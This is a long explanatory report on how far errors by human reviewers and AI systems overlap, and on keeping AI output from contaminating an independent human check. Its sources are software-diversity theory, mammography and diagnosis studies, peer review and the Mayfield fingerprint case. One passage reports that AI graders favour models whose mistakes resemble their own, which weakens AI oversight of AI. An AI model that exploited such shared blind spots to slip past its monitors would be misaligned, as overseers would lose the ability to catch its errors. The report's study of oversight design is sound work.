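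A different method might even reverse the pattern. Suppose the unassisted reviewers spend their time visiting premises and skim the paperwork, and so miss 12% of ordinary filings but only 2% of hard ones. Their overall miss rate is still 10%, but the tracks now share fewer than 3 misses per 1,000.

The figures in the table also imply that two different kinds of track can share more misses than two of the same kind. Two AI-assisted tracks with the same miss rates, independent within each class, would share 10 misses, compared with 14 for the mixed pair, because the AI-assisted track is better on both classes. But they would probably not be independent within each class if both used the same AI model, since the model would be likely to overlook the same cases in both tracks.

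### Radiologists with a computer aid

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi applied this reasoning to breast cancer screening in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (2003). A computer tool marks the features of an X-ray that a specialist, called a reader, should examine. The reader then decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. The paper's models cover only patients who have cancer, so every error is a miss.

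Their parallel model represents the use the tool's designers intended, in which the reader examines the X-ray alone before looking at the tool's marks. The signs of a cancer go unnoticed only if both the reader and the tool miss them. The probability of that is the product of their failure rates plus a covariance, as in Littlewood and Miller's formula. The reader may also notice the signs but wrongly judge them harmless, which the tool does nothing to prevent.

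Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers work this way. Noticing and judging may not be separate steps in a reader's mind, which makes their error rates hard to measure, and a reader may look at the marks from the start. In the sequential model, therefore, the tool goes first and may influence everything the reader does. For a class of cases *x*,

P(reader misses) = *r*(*x*) + *m*(*x*) × *t*(*x*),

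where *r*(*x*) is the probability that the reader misses a cancer the tool has marked, and *m*(*x*) is the probability that the tool fails to mark it. The index *t*(*x*) is the difference between the reader's miss rate when the tool has failed and when it has succeeded. At *t* = 0 the reader does equally well either way. At *t* = 1 the reader is right exactly when the tool is right.

They tried the model on invented figures of a realistic size.

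| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in ordinary screening | 90% | 10% |
| Tool fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses it when the tool has marked it | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses it when the tool has failed | 18% | 90% |
| Index *t* | 0.04 | 0.50 |

Overall, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the tool's failures on easy cancers to a tenth lowers this only to 18.7%, while the same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. Per 1,000 cancers, the first improvement removes 57 of the tool's failures but prevents only about 2 of the reader's misses, while the second removes 37 failures and prevents about 18 misses. Readers find most easy cancers with or without the tool, so its failures on them cause few extra misses. With a perfect tool, the reader would still miss 16.6%, because readers also misjudge cancers that the tool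 has marked.

This prediction assumes that readers behave the same way when the tool improves. Strigini and colleagues acknowledge that readers might become less attentive, though they suspect that the tool's misses are too rare in screening for readers to notice a change. The result also depends on the mix of cases. In a trial with twice the proportion of difficult cancers, the same reader and tool would miss 23.5% of cancers instead of 18.9%. An agency that tests its tracks on a sample with a larger share of hard filings than its normal caseload has to reweight the results before applying them to that caseload.

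The sequential model applies within the AI-assisted track, and also to an unassisted track whose reviewers have seen the AI's output. Two tracks that have had no contact are closer to the parallel model, in which the covariance comes only from the cases.

### Dividing shared misses into three parts

The distinction between these two situations suggests a way to break down an observed rate of shared misses. A formula in the review by Littlewood and colleagues does this for cases that have been sorted into classes:

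shared-miss rate = product of the two miss rates + covariance between classes + average covariance within classes.

The covariance between classes measures shared difficulty, which is how much the two tracks' miss rates rise and fall together from one class to another. If the cases within each class are equally hard, the covariance within classes should be about zero unless the tracks have had contact, so a substantial value is a sign of contamination.

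Suppose the invented agency finds 20 shared misses per 1,000 defective filings. The product of the two tracks' miss rates accounts for 6 of them, and the difference between ordinary and hard filings accounts for another 8. The remaining 6 are not enough to conclude that the AI's output has reached the unassisted reviewers.

But filings within the hard class may also vary in difficulty. For example, 100 of them might be moderately hard, with miss rates of 7% for the AI-assisted track and 10% for the unassisted one, and the other 100 very hard, with miss rates of 37% and 50%. The averages would still be 22% and 30%. Without any contact, both tracks would miss, on average, 0.7 of the moderately hard filings, 18.5 of the very hard ones and 0.8 of the ordinary ones, for a total of 20. Splitting the hard class this way would therefore show that shared difficulty accounts for all of the apparent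 contamination.

Strigini and colleagues warn that a high value of their index, *t*, may mean that the tool's output strongly affects readers. It may also mean that a class contains easier cases, on which tool and reader both succeed, and harder ones, on which both fail.

*The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) reports data from a British trial that show how misleading the index can be. Fifty readers each judged 60 cancers with and without the tool's marks. With the marks, they missed 12.4% of the cancers that the tool had marked correctly and 59.4% of those it had not, which gives an index of 0.47. Without the marks, the same readers missed 14.0% and 57.1%, an index of 0.43. Most of the apparent influence was therefore present even when readers could not see the marks. The comparison is imperfect because the order of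 the two conditions varied and some readers had already seen the marked version. In a follow-up with more cancers that the tool had failed to mark, however, readers who saw its output did markedly worse than a similar group who did not.

A case may also be hard because of a feature that nobody thought to record. Bishop reports that some pairs of faults in the reactor-protection programs caused failures together far more often than expected, though the faults had little or nothing in common. This happened because of how the programs combined their results. They switched an output on if any of several conditions held, so an error in one condition affected the output only when all the others were off. The errors in both programs therefore caused failures on the same inputs.

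In review, one defect is often enough to flag a filing. If a reviewer overlooks each defect with probability 30%, independently of the others, a filing with one defect gets through 30% of the time and a filing with three defects less than 3% of the time. Most of the filings that each track misses will therefore have a single defect, so the two tracks will tend to miss the same filings. An agency that does not record the number of defects could mistake this overlap for contamination between the tracks.

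Conversely, an agency can mistake the AI's influence for a difference in difficulty between classes of filing. This happens when it sorts filings by something the AI produced, such as whether the AI's summary mentions the missing annex, and the summary influences both tracks. The agency should instead sort filings by features they had before the AI processed them. Sorting this way still will not reveal contamination through earlier training, which changes the kinds of filing that unassisted reviewers find hard. To detect that, the agency needs to compare those reviewers with others who have not had the same exposure.

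### Common causes to look for

The formulas require miss rates for each class of case, and a new pair of tracks will not have them. Someone setting up or judging the pair can still look for circumstances that would make both tracks fail on the same filings.

- Do both tracks rely on the same case file? An unreadable scan then affects both, and so does a gap in an AI-made index or summary. It helps if one track gets some of its evidence elsewhere, for example by requesting statements directly from the bank.

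- Do both follow the same guidance? In one of the experiments Bishop reviews, three teams wrote reactor-shutdown programs, and only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of them were specification faults. Ordinary quality checks may similarly remove individual slips and leave the errors that both tracks learned from the manual. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, note a difficulty with correcting such errors. A clarification sent to every team removes one cause of shared faults, but it can also spread one team's view of the problem to the others. They argue that some communication may be better than complete isolation if it makes each team accurate enough. An agency should therefore correct a faulty rule for both tracks, but avoid circulating one track's worked solution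 along with the correction.

- Did both learn from the same examples? If the agency trained its reviewers and its AI model on the same archive of past decisions, a type of fraud that earlier staff never recognised may be unfamiliar to both. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, examine a similar trade-off in software, where testing makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. Shared examples may still be worthwhile if they prevent enough errors in each track. Keeping some examples for one track only would preserve part of the difference.

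- Do both face the same deadlines? An ordinary filing can become a hard one if it arrives in the last week of the tax year, when reviewers in both tracks have half the usual time. The classes in the three-part formula can be periods or working conditions as well as types of case, and Littlewood and colleagues mention day and night shifts as an example. An agency can therefore record the backlog on the day of each review and check whether shared misses cluster when it is high. Staggering the two tracks' deadlines may help.

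- Is the evidence missing altogether? In the follow-up by Alberdi and colleagues, six of the 30 cancers were probably impossible to detect on an X-ray, and the researchers removed them from the analysis. For a regulator, undeclared income that leaves no trace in the file is just as invisible, however many reviewers read that file. Only new information, such as employer records or an interview, can reveal it.

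## Estimating how far human and AI errors overlap before any contact

Theory predicts that two separate tracks will share more misses than they would if their errors were independent, but not how many more. For a first estimate, an assessor needs studies in which people and AI judged the same cases without seeing each other's answers. The studies here come from medicine, image authentication and scientific peer review. They compare people's judgments with those of AI working alone, whereas in an AI-assisted track, people use the AI. Those people may overlook some of the same things as unassisted reviewers, and the studies do not measure that part of the overlap.

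### Diagnoses from written cases

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written medical cases. The physicians gave 40,762 answers on an online platform. They could list one or more possible diagnoses per answer, while each model had to list five. An answer counts as a miss here if it omits the correct diagnosis, which the case's author and a medical editorial board had settled beforehand.

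The published rates are enough to work out how far the errors overlap. When a model missed the diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30–38% of the time. If the errors were independent, the figure would have been 51%, the physicians' success rate across all cases. Zöller and colleagues conclude that people and models make different kinds of errors, and physicians did help considerably when a model failed, but the gap suggests that the two miss the same cases more often than they would by chance.

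| | Most accurate model | Least accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Model misses | 34% | 54% |
| Physician misses | 49% | 49% |
| Both miss | 24% | 34% |
| Both miss, if errors were independent | 17% | 26% |
| Overlap ratio | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Phi | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Combining the answers of five physicians reduced the human miss rate to 22%, and these groups listed the right diagnosis in 55–65% of the cases that a model missed. Yet the overlap ratio rose to between 1.6 and 2.0, because pooling removes many individual lapses, which rarely coincide with a model's errors, and leaves the cases that are hard for nearly everyone. A second track can therefore be more useful even when the overlap ratio is higher.

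When a physician and a model were both wrong, they often gave different wrong answers. Two models were more likely to name the same wrong diagnosis than a physician and a model were. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on another (13% expected by chance).

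In diagnosis, two different wrong answers are useful because the disagreement is a reason to look again. Reviewers who only pass or flag a filing lose this benefit, since two misses always look like agreement. An agency could recover some of it by having both tracks record an intermediate result, such as the income figure each calculated. Two different wrong figures would then reveal a problem even if both tracks passed the filing.

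The rates may not carry over to ordinary practice. The platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over very common or very difficult ones. Physicians who listed only one diagnosis also had fewer chances to be right than a model that listed five. The models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, date from early 2024 or earlier.

### Cancers that two radiologists missed

*AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) examined 729 breast cancers from an Australian screening programme in which two radiologists read every mammogram separately. All 729 patients had an earlier screening that both radiologists reported as normal. Expert radiologists reviewed the earlier images and judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and should have led to further tests. Two AI models found 83% and 80% of these missed cancers, compared with 90%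 and 87% of the others.

The first pair of figures suggests that AI could add a great deal, even to two human readers. But the models missed 17% and 20% of the cancers that the radiologists had missed, and only about 10% and 13% of those they had caught. The AI was therefore about 1.6 times as likely to miss a cancer if both radiologists had missed it. For both models, the overlap ratio is 1.4 and phi is 0.09.

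Tumour size does not fully explain this. The better model found 88% of the cancers in the smallest size group, compared with 83% of those the radiologists had missed. Both models also did worse on cancers whose location two experts marked differently, another sign that some images are difficult for both people and AI.

Training the models further on images from the same programme made them more accurate but hardly changed the overlap. The better model's miss rate fell from 31% to 17% on cancers that the radiologists had missed, and from 21% to about 10% on the others. An agency that tunes its AI on its own files may likewise find that the tool improves on every kind of filing but still does worst on those that people miss.

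But the 83% may overstate how much AI would help. The paper doesn't make clear whether the models read the earlier images, which the radiologists had cleared, or the later ones that led to the diagnosis. The better model found 89% of the cancers that had been invisible at the earlier screening, so it must have read the later images in those cases. If it read the later images in every case, the result shows that the missed cancers were still harder than average to detect after they had had time to grow, but not that AI could have caught them at the earlier screening.

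van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, looked at what kinds of cancer each side misses. From 1,829 mammography examinations they selected 26 cancers on which a commercial AI system and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The AI had missed 15 of them and radiologists 11. The cancers that the AI missed were smaller, with a median of 9 mm compared with 21 mm. Fourteen radiologists then examined all 26, and they reported suspicious calcium deposits about twice as often in the cancers that people had missed. van Winkel and colleagues suggest that people had more often overlooked a cancer altogether, while the AI had more often scored one just below its threshold for recall.

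If that is right, people and AI fail in different ways, which is encouraging for pairing them. But the sample is tiny, and 10 of the 11 cancers that people missed came from one centre. The design also leaves out every cancer that both people and AI missed, so it cannot show how many there were.

### A range for the invented agency

In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models judged images to detect synthetic legal evidence, a task close to the work of a court. Across 999 images, the correlation between people's correctness and a model's was between 0.26 and 0.34. These correlations combine misses and false alarms, so a shared tendency to call images genuine could raise them even if no particular image is hard for both.

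The invented agency can now try out these figures on its own miss rates of 6% and 10%.

| Borrowed figure | Shared misses per 1,000 defective filings | AI-assisted misses that the unassisted track catches |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 6 | 54 of 60 |
| Overlap ratio of 1.4 (diagnoses, mammograms) | 8 | 52 of 60 |
| Phi of 0.09 (mammograms) | 12 | 48 of 60 |
| Phi of 0.3 (diagnoses, images) | 27 | 33 of 60 |

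The results differ so much because the studies had higher miss rates than the agency. When physicians miss half the cases, the overlap ratio cannot go much above 2, so a ratio of 1.4 covers a substantial part of the possible range. At the agency's miss rates, the ratio can reach 10, and a phi of 0.3 corresponds to a ratio of more than 4.

The miss rates in the mammography study, about 12% for the better model and 25% for the radiologists, are the closest to the agency's, which favours the higher catch rates in the table. But the agency's catch rate could be lower, because rare errors tend to be concentrated on hard cases and its reviewers may face deliberate deception, which radiologists looking for tumours do not. Without data of its own, the agency might expect the unassisted track to catch between half and nearly nine-tenths of what the AI-assisted track misses, and it would be prudent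 to plan for the lower end.

### Reviewers of the same scientific papers

Peer review provides newer evidence, with models from late 2025 and 2026. Most of it concerns the points reviewers raise, which show only indirectly what they miss.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* split the reviews of 82 Nature-family papers into single criticisms and compared them across reviewers. Two criticisms matched if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. Matches made up 3.4% of pairs from two human reviewers, 5.1% of pairs from a human and an AI reviewer, and 20.9% of pairs from two AI reviewers. A second human raised 25.8% of the points in a human's review, and an AI reviewer raised 27.1%. By these measures, an AI reviewer overlapped with a human about as much as another human did, while AI reviewers overlapped much more with one another.

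About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points matched nothing in any human review, and the experts judged 82% of those points to be correct. Three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of a human reviewer's points, though they raised 59% of the ones that experts had rated correct, significant and well supported. These figures are approximate because each AI review could contain at most five points and a language model decided which criticisms matched. The researchers corrected for that model's error rate, but the 5.1% for human–AI pairs still has a confidence interval from 0.3% to 9%.

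An AI reviewer commented on the same part of the paper as a human much more often than it made the same criticism. For 64% of a human's points, the AI also commented on the relevant part of the paper, compared with 44% for a second human. Reviewers can look at the same figure and notice different things, so an agency should not estimate overlap by comparing which pages or line items its two tracks comment on.

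Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, found less agreement about what to comment on. Of the paragraphs in a paper that drew comments from either human reviewers or three AI systems, about 23% drew comments from both. Humans wrote 39% of the comments overall but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as comments on whether its contribution was new. The AI systems concentrated on technical details and unsupported claims.

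Some of this difference probably comes from the task rather than ability. Conferences ask human reviewers whether a paper is worth publishing, while the AI systems were told to find specific problems. An agency that gave its unassisted reviewers the same checklist as its AI might lose part of the difference it hoped for.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a smaller comparison, supports the same conclusion. Experts and language models assessed research on microbes and cancer. The models tended to list the same limitations as one another, while the experts listed different, complementary ones. The errors that only people noticed included Venn diagrams with wrong numbers and a mislabelled category in a results table.

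### Nine AI judges with the information of two

Because AI reviewers are cheap, an agency may consider replacing a human track with several of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much a panel of AI judges gains from its size. Nine models from seven developers each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference standard was the majority answer of 100 people.

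The average phi between two judges' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent judges. If each judge's errors have variance *v* and every pair has correlation φ, the average of *k* judges has variance *v*[1 + (*k* − 1)φ]/*k*. An average of *n* independent judges has variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

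The nine judges therefore provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. As *k* grows, *n* approaches 1/φ, so no number of similar judges would provide more information than about 2.6 independent ones.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that the majority would have been right on about 94% if the judges had the same error rates but made their errors independently. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

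Choosing models from different developers helped very little. The average phi was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers, and the most correlated pair, at 0.60, was an Anthropic model and a Google model. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between one Google model and one from the company Writer, yet the two gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Asking Kohli's judges to reason step by step raised their average phi to 0.46.

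Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a judge who disagrees with the majority on them is not clearly wrong. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent ones. Differences in how much people disagreed on each item explained only 7% of the gap between 94% and 72%. The models therefore shared many errors on items that people did not find especially hard, where a human track would be most useful.

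Kohli estimates that human panels are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. The estimate is rough because Kohli draws ten answers per item from the pooled responses and treats the people who gave them as interchangeable.

### Replacing the human track with a second AI

The number of effective judges describes how much a panel gains from averaging or voting. Under the either-track rule, an agency instead needs to know how many of the first track's misses the second would catch. Suppose the invented agency replaces its unassisted reviewers, who miss 10% of defective filings, with a second AI that misses only 6%. Suppose also that the AI-assisted track makes much the same errors as its AI.

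| Second track | Miss rate | Phi with the first track | First-track misses it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 0.3 | 33 of 60 |
| Second AI, average pair of Kohli's judges | 6% | 0.39 | 34 of 60 |
| Second AI, least correlated pair in the image study | 6% | 0.66 | 19 of 60 |
| Second AI, most correlated pair in the image study | 6% | 0.84 | 9 of 60 |

The second AI matches the human track only if its phi with the first AI is below about 0.42. If the human track's phi is 0.09, as in the mammography study, the second AI's phi would have to be below 0.16.

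*Can You Trust What You See?* offers the best available comparison because it measured error correlation on the same images both between models and between people and a model. The correlation was 0.66 to 0.84 between two models and at most 0.34 between people and a model. Results from forecasting are similar. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

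Other results are more favorable to a second AI. The correlations between AI systems that looked for planted errors in astrophysics papers ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, so some pairs would pass the 0.42 test. Nguyen and colleagues also planted errors in papers, and the best model found 71.6% of them. Six models together found 83.3%, so the other five caught about 41% of the errors the best one missed. That gain took five extra models, and Nguyen and colleagues did not count the false alarms those models added. A language model wrote the planted errors, which may have made them easier for other language models to find.

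A second AI is probably a weaker check if it grades the first one's findings instead of reviewing the filings from scratch. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade other models' answers. The graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

A second AI can therefore be worth adding, especially if the agency has measured how much its errors overlap with those of the first. It is a doubtful replacement for people, and it cannot serve as a backup if the agency has to stop using AI altogether.

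### Whether overlap grows as models improve

Better models make fewer errors, but their remaining errors may be more alike. Two large studies from 2025 found this pattern in pairs of models. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity, measured as agreement beyond what the models' accuracy alone would produce, rose with accuracy. Question difficulty did not explain the trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

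Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more errors, testing 349 models on one set of questions and 71 on another. Among the 71, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. Having the same developer added only 2 points.

Mistakes in the answer key could produce part of this pattern. If the official answer is wrong, two good models will agree on the true one and the researchers will count a shared error. The trend may also depend on the task, since stronger models had more distinctive failures in the study of 224 programming problems. Both 2025 studies used multiple-choice questions and models that newer ones have overtaken, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

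There is less evidence on whether AI errors are becoming more like human errors. Goel and colleagues cite research from 2021 in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more similar to people's. *HUME* (2025) compared people with nine language models on 19 combinations of task and language. People and models tended to do well on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.52, but the correlation was no higher for the stronger models (0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.57 for the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini). A correlation between whole tasks is also little evidence of whether people and models fail on the same cases within a task.

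The same limit applies to studies of error types. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that language models make different types of reasoning error in proportions similar to people's. But Amoei and colleagues point out that making the same type of error does not prove that people and models err on the same cases. A doctor and a model may both give too much weight to a first impression, the doctor because of a recent patient and the model because of the order of the facts in its prompt. Amoei and colleagues also see a reason to expect convergence, since a model trained on medical texts written by people may absorb the rules of thumb that mislead doctors.

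The five models in the diagnosis study differed widely in accuracy, which allows a rough test of whether the correlation between human and AI errors changes as the AI improves. There is no sign of a trend, since phi between physician and model was about 0.3 for both the best and the worst model. But the physicians were right and the model wrong in only 10% of all cases with the best model, compared with 20% with the worst. An agency whose AI improves should therefore expect its unassisted track to catch fewer additional defects, even if the correlation between their errors stays the same.

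## Keeping the AI's answer out of the unassisted track

The overlap estimates from medicine and peer review describe people and AI that had no contact. When both tracks work in the same office, the AI's output can reach an unassisted reviewer on the case in hand by at least five routes. (Habits that reviewers bring from earlier work with AI are a separate problem.)

| Route | Safeguard | Cost | Sign of failure |
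|---|---|---|---|
| A visible verdict or risk score | Hide it until the reviewer has filed a verdict that nobody can change | Reviewers do without the AI's help | Access logs show that reviewers opened the AI's result first |
| An AI-written summary of the file | Give reviewers the original documents | Longer reading time | Reviewers repeat mistakes that appear only in the summary |
| A candidate that software selected | Mix in candidates known to be wrong | Time spent on comparisons that lead nowhere | Reviewers confirm the wrong candidates |
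| A colleague who has seen the output | Withhold the colleague's verdict and delay discussion | More staff, and less help with unclear rules | Reviewers disagree less often when they know the first verdict |
| Covert use of AI | Manageable caseloads, devices without AI tools, spot checks | Money, and some of the staff's goodwill | Hidden markers turn up in reviews, or staff admit use in anonymous surveys |

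### A verdict the reviewer can see

People who see a wrong verdict often adopt it, even when they know the field well. The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the figures measure how people respond to advice, not how often a real tool would mislead them.

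Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. About 70% of the participants chose to read the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

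The comparison group in that trial received correct advice, so the 14 points combine the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. Research on mammography can separate the two because some readers worked without a computer. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, had 20 readers judge 60 cases with a computer's marks and 19 other readers judge the same cases without them. The tool failed on 20 of the 30 cancers, and on nine of those it placed no marks. Readers who saw the blank output recalled those nine patients 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers who worked without the tool.

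The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. Readers who saw the tool's marks also did somewhat worse on cancers that it had marked correctly (81% against 90%), so they may have been less skilled. But they trailed by 9 points on those cancers and by 25 on the unmarked ones, so they apparently took the absence of a mark as reassurance. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the tool had missed its usual proportion of cancers, when it had missed about twice that.

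Hiding the AI's verdict is not enough if reviewers can work it out. If an agency sends its unassisted reviewers only filings that the AI-assisted track has passed, the reviewers know that track's verdict before they open the file. Sending them a random sample of all filings avoids this, much as DWP's control group does.

Seeing the AI's answer may harm the best reviewers' decisions the most. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the British trial in which 50 readers judged 60 cancers with and without the computer's marks. The marks had made no significant difference on average, but the reanalysis found two opposite effects. With the marks, the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancers from normal cases recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six best readers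 recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones.

This finding is tentative because Povyakalo and colleagues set the boundaries between groups after looking at the results, and the figure for the six best readers is based on about 90 decisions in each condition. They also ranked readers by their performance without marks, so some of the six may just have been lucky in that condition, though the researchers think this had little influence. If the effect is real, an agency that puts its best people on the unassisted track has a particular reason to keep the AI's output from them, since shared misses tend to be hard cases.

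The usual safeguard is to record the human verdict first. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians write down their own judgment in every case before they see the model's. An agency can do the same by locking each verdict when the reviewer files it. The locked verdict must stay in the unassisted track even if the reviewer later sees the AI's answer and changes their mind. The change may well be right, but the new verdict belongs to the AI-assisted track.

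Reviewers may resent not seeing the AI's answer, because it would often have helped them. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 42 orthopaedic physicians to diagnose 40 cases alone and then again after reading a model's suggestions. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among intermediate-rank physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. Both rounds were on the same day, so seeing each case a second time may explain part of the improvement.

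Such gains can improve each reviewer while causing the two tracks together to miss more defective filings. In the invented agency with ordinary and hard filings, the unassisted reviewers miss 100 of 1,000 defective filings but catch 46 of the 60 that the AI-assisted track misses. If they gained access to the AI and their own misses fell to 70, but they caught only 20 of those 60, the agency's misses under the either-track rule would rise from 14 to 40.

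Influence can also run from the person to the AI. In a randomised trial with 70 US physicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had a customised version of GPT-4 list possible diagnoses either before or after the physician did. They later checked a sample of 58 cases to see how often the model's list contained all three of a physician's initial diagnoses. It did so in 48% of cases when the model had received the physician's answers first, and in 3% when it had not. (The preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), explains that the physicians' answers in both comparisons came from the group that answered before the model.)

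The researchers chose this analysis after reading the transcripts, and the sample is small, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. It arose even though the model was told to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. An agency should therefore remove the unassisted reviewers' notes from the file before the AI processes it, because telling the AI to ignore them may not work.

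In the same trial, physicians scored 75% on their own, 82% when they consulted the model second and 85% when they consulted it first. For final diagnoses and next steps, consulting it first was better by about 9 points. A hospital that wants the best single answer might reasonably show physicians the AI's opinion at the start, but it should not do so if it wants their review to be a check on the AI.

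### An AI-written summary

A summary can influence a reviewer even if it gives no verdict, because it affects which facts the reviewer notices. The organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, seem to have had this in mind in 2026, when they let some peer reviewers ask an AI to explain concepts in a paper but not to summarise it.

Some evidence suggests that AI-prepared material has little detectable effect on the work of people who use it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some physicians had a chatbot's help with consultations. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of physicians without the chatbot, and the two groups did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment. This suggests that physicians did not simply copy the chatbot. But the analysis covered notes in general,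 and an agency needs to know what happens when the AI has left out something important.

The safe course is to give unassisted reviewers the original documents, along with a table of contents made by a person or ordinary software. They will need more time per file, so a small team will review fewer files. The agency may also have to pay for human translations of files in a foreign language. It can easily check for leaks by looking for the AI's errors in the unassisted reviewers' notes. If an AI summary gives the wrong date for an invoice and the same date appears in a reviewer's notes, the reviewer has probably seen the summary.

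### The Mayfield fingerprint

After bombs exploded on commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spanish authorities sent the FBI images of partial fingerprints from plastic bags that had held detonators. The FBI searched for them in its national fingerprint database, according to its *Statement on Brandon Mayfield Case* (2004). An examiner matched one print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, who was among the candidates the software returned. A second examiner, a unit chief and an expert whom the court appointed after Mayfield's arrest all agreed with the match, but all four people were wrong. Spanish police, who had doubted the match, traced the print to an Algerian man.

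The software searched a huge number of records and showed a person the closest ones. It was not AI in the modern sense, but an AI does the same thing when it links a tax return to a known fraudster. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, identifies this search as one source of the error. Forensic Resources, a website on forensic evidence, quotes the review's warning about "the elevated danger of encountering a close non-match" in such searches.

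A large database makes near-matches more likely. Suppose one print in ten million looks enough like the print from the bag to fool an examiner. A search of 40 million prints would then find four such prints on average, even if the person who left the print is not in the database. Every examiner who checks one of those four faces an unusually hard comparison, so an error rate from ordinary casework can't reliably predict how often examiners will be wrong together.

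The examiners also let Mayfield's print influence how they read the blurred one. After finding real similarities, they began to see further features in the blurred print that were clear only in Mayfield's. They also overlooked what the Inspector General called "important differences" between the two, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI's Sloppy Work* (2006). The second examiner knew that a colleague had already declared a match. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Report faults FBI in train bombings investigation* also reports the finding that examiners were probably more reluctant to reconsider because Mayfield was a Muslim convert.

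The court's expert was independent of the FBI but did not catch its error, because the expert compared the same two prints and knew what the FBI had concluded. The Spanish police, who had a different candidate, corrected the error.

An agency can guard against this in two ways. The first examiner can record the features of the crime-scene print before seeing any candidate, which makes it harder to add features later to fit a candidate. The verifier can receive the print with several candidates, some known to be wrong, without being told which one a colleague chose or whether anyone chose one. The wrong candidates should be close look-alikes, or the verifier will dismiss them at a glance. Preparing them takes work, but they also let the agency count the errors verifiers make by confirming a wrong candidate.

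Discovering such an error can also create a lot of work. According to the report's chapter on the *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses*, the laboratory afterwards revised its procedures, went back over earlier database identifications from digital prints, and began reviewing the cases of prisoners who faced execution and whose convictions or sentences might have rested on an FBI fingerprint match.

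### Two verifiers under the EU AI Act

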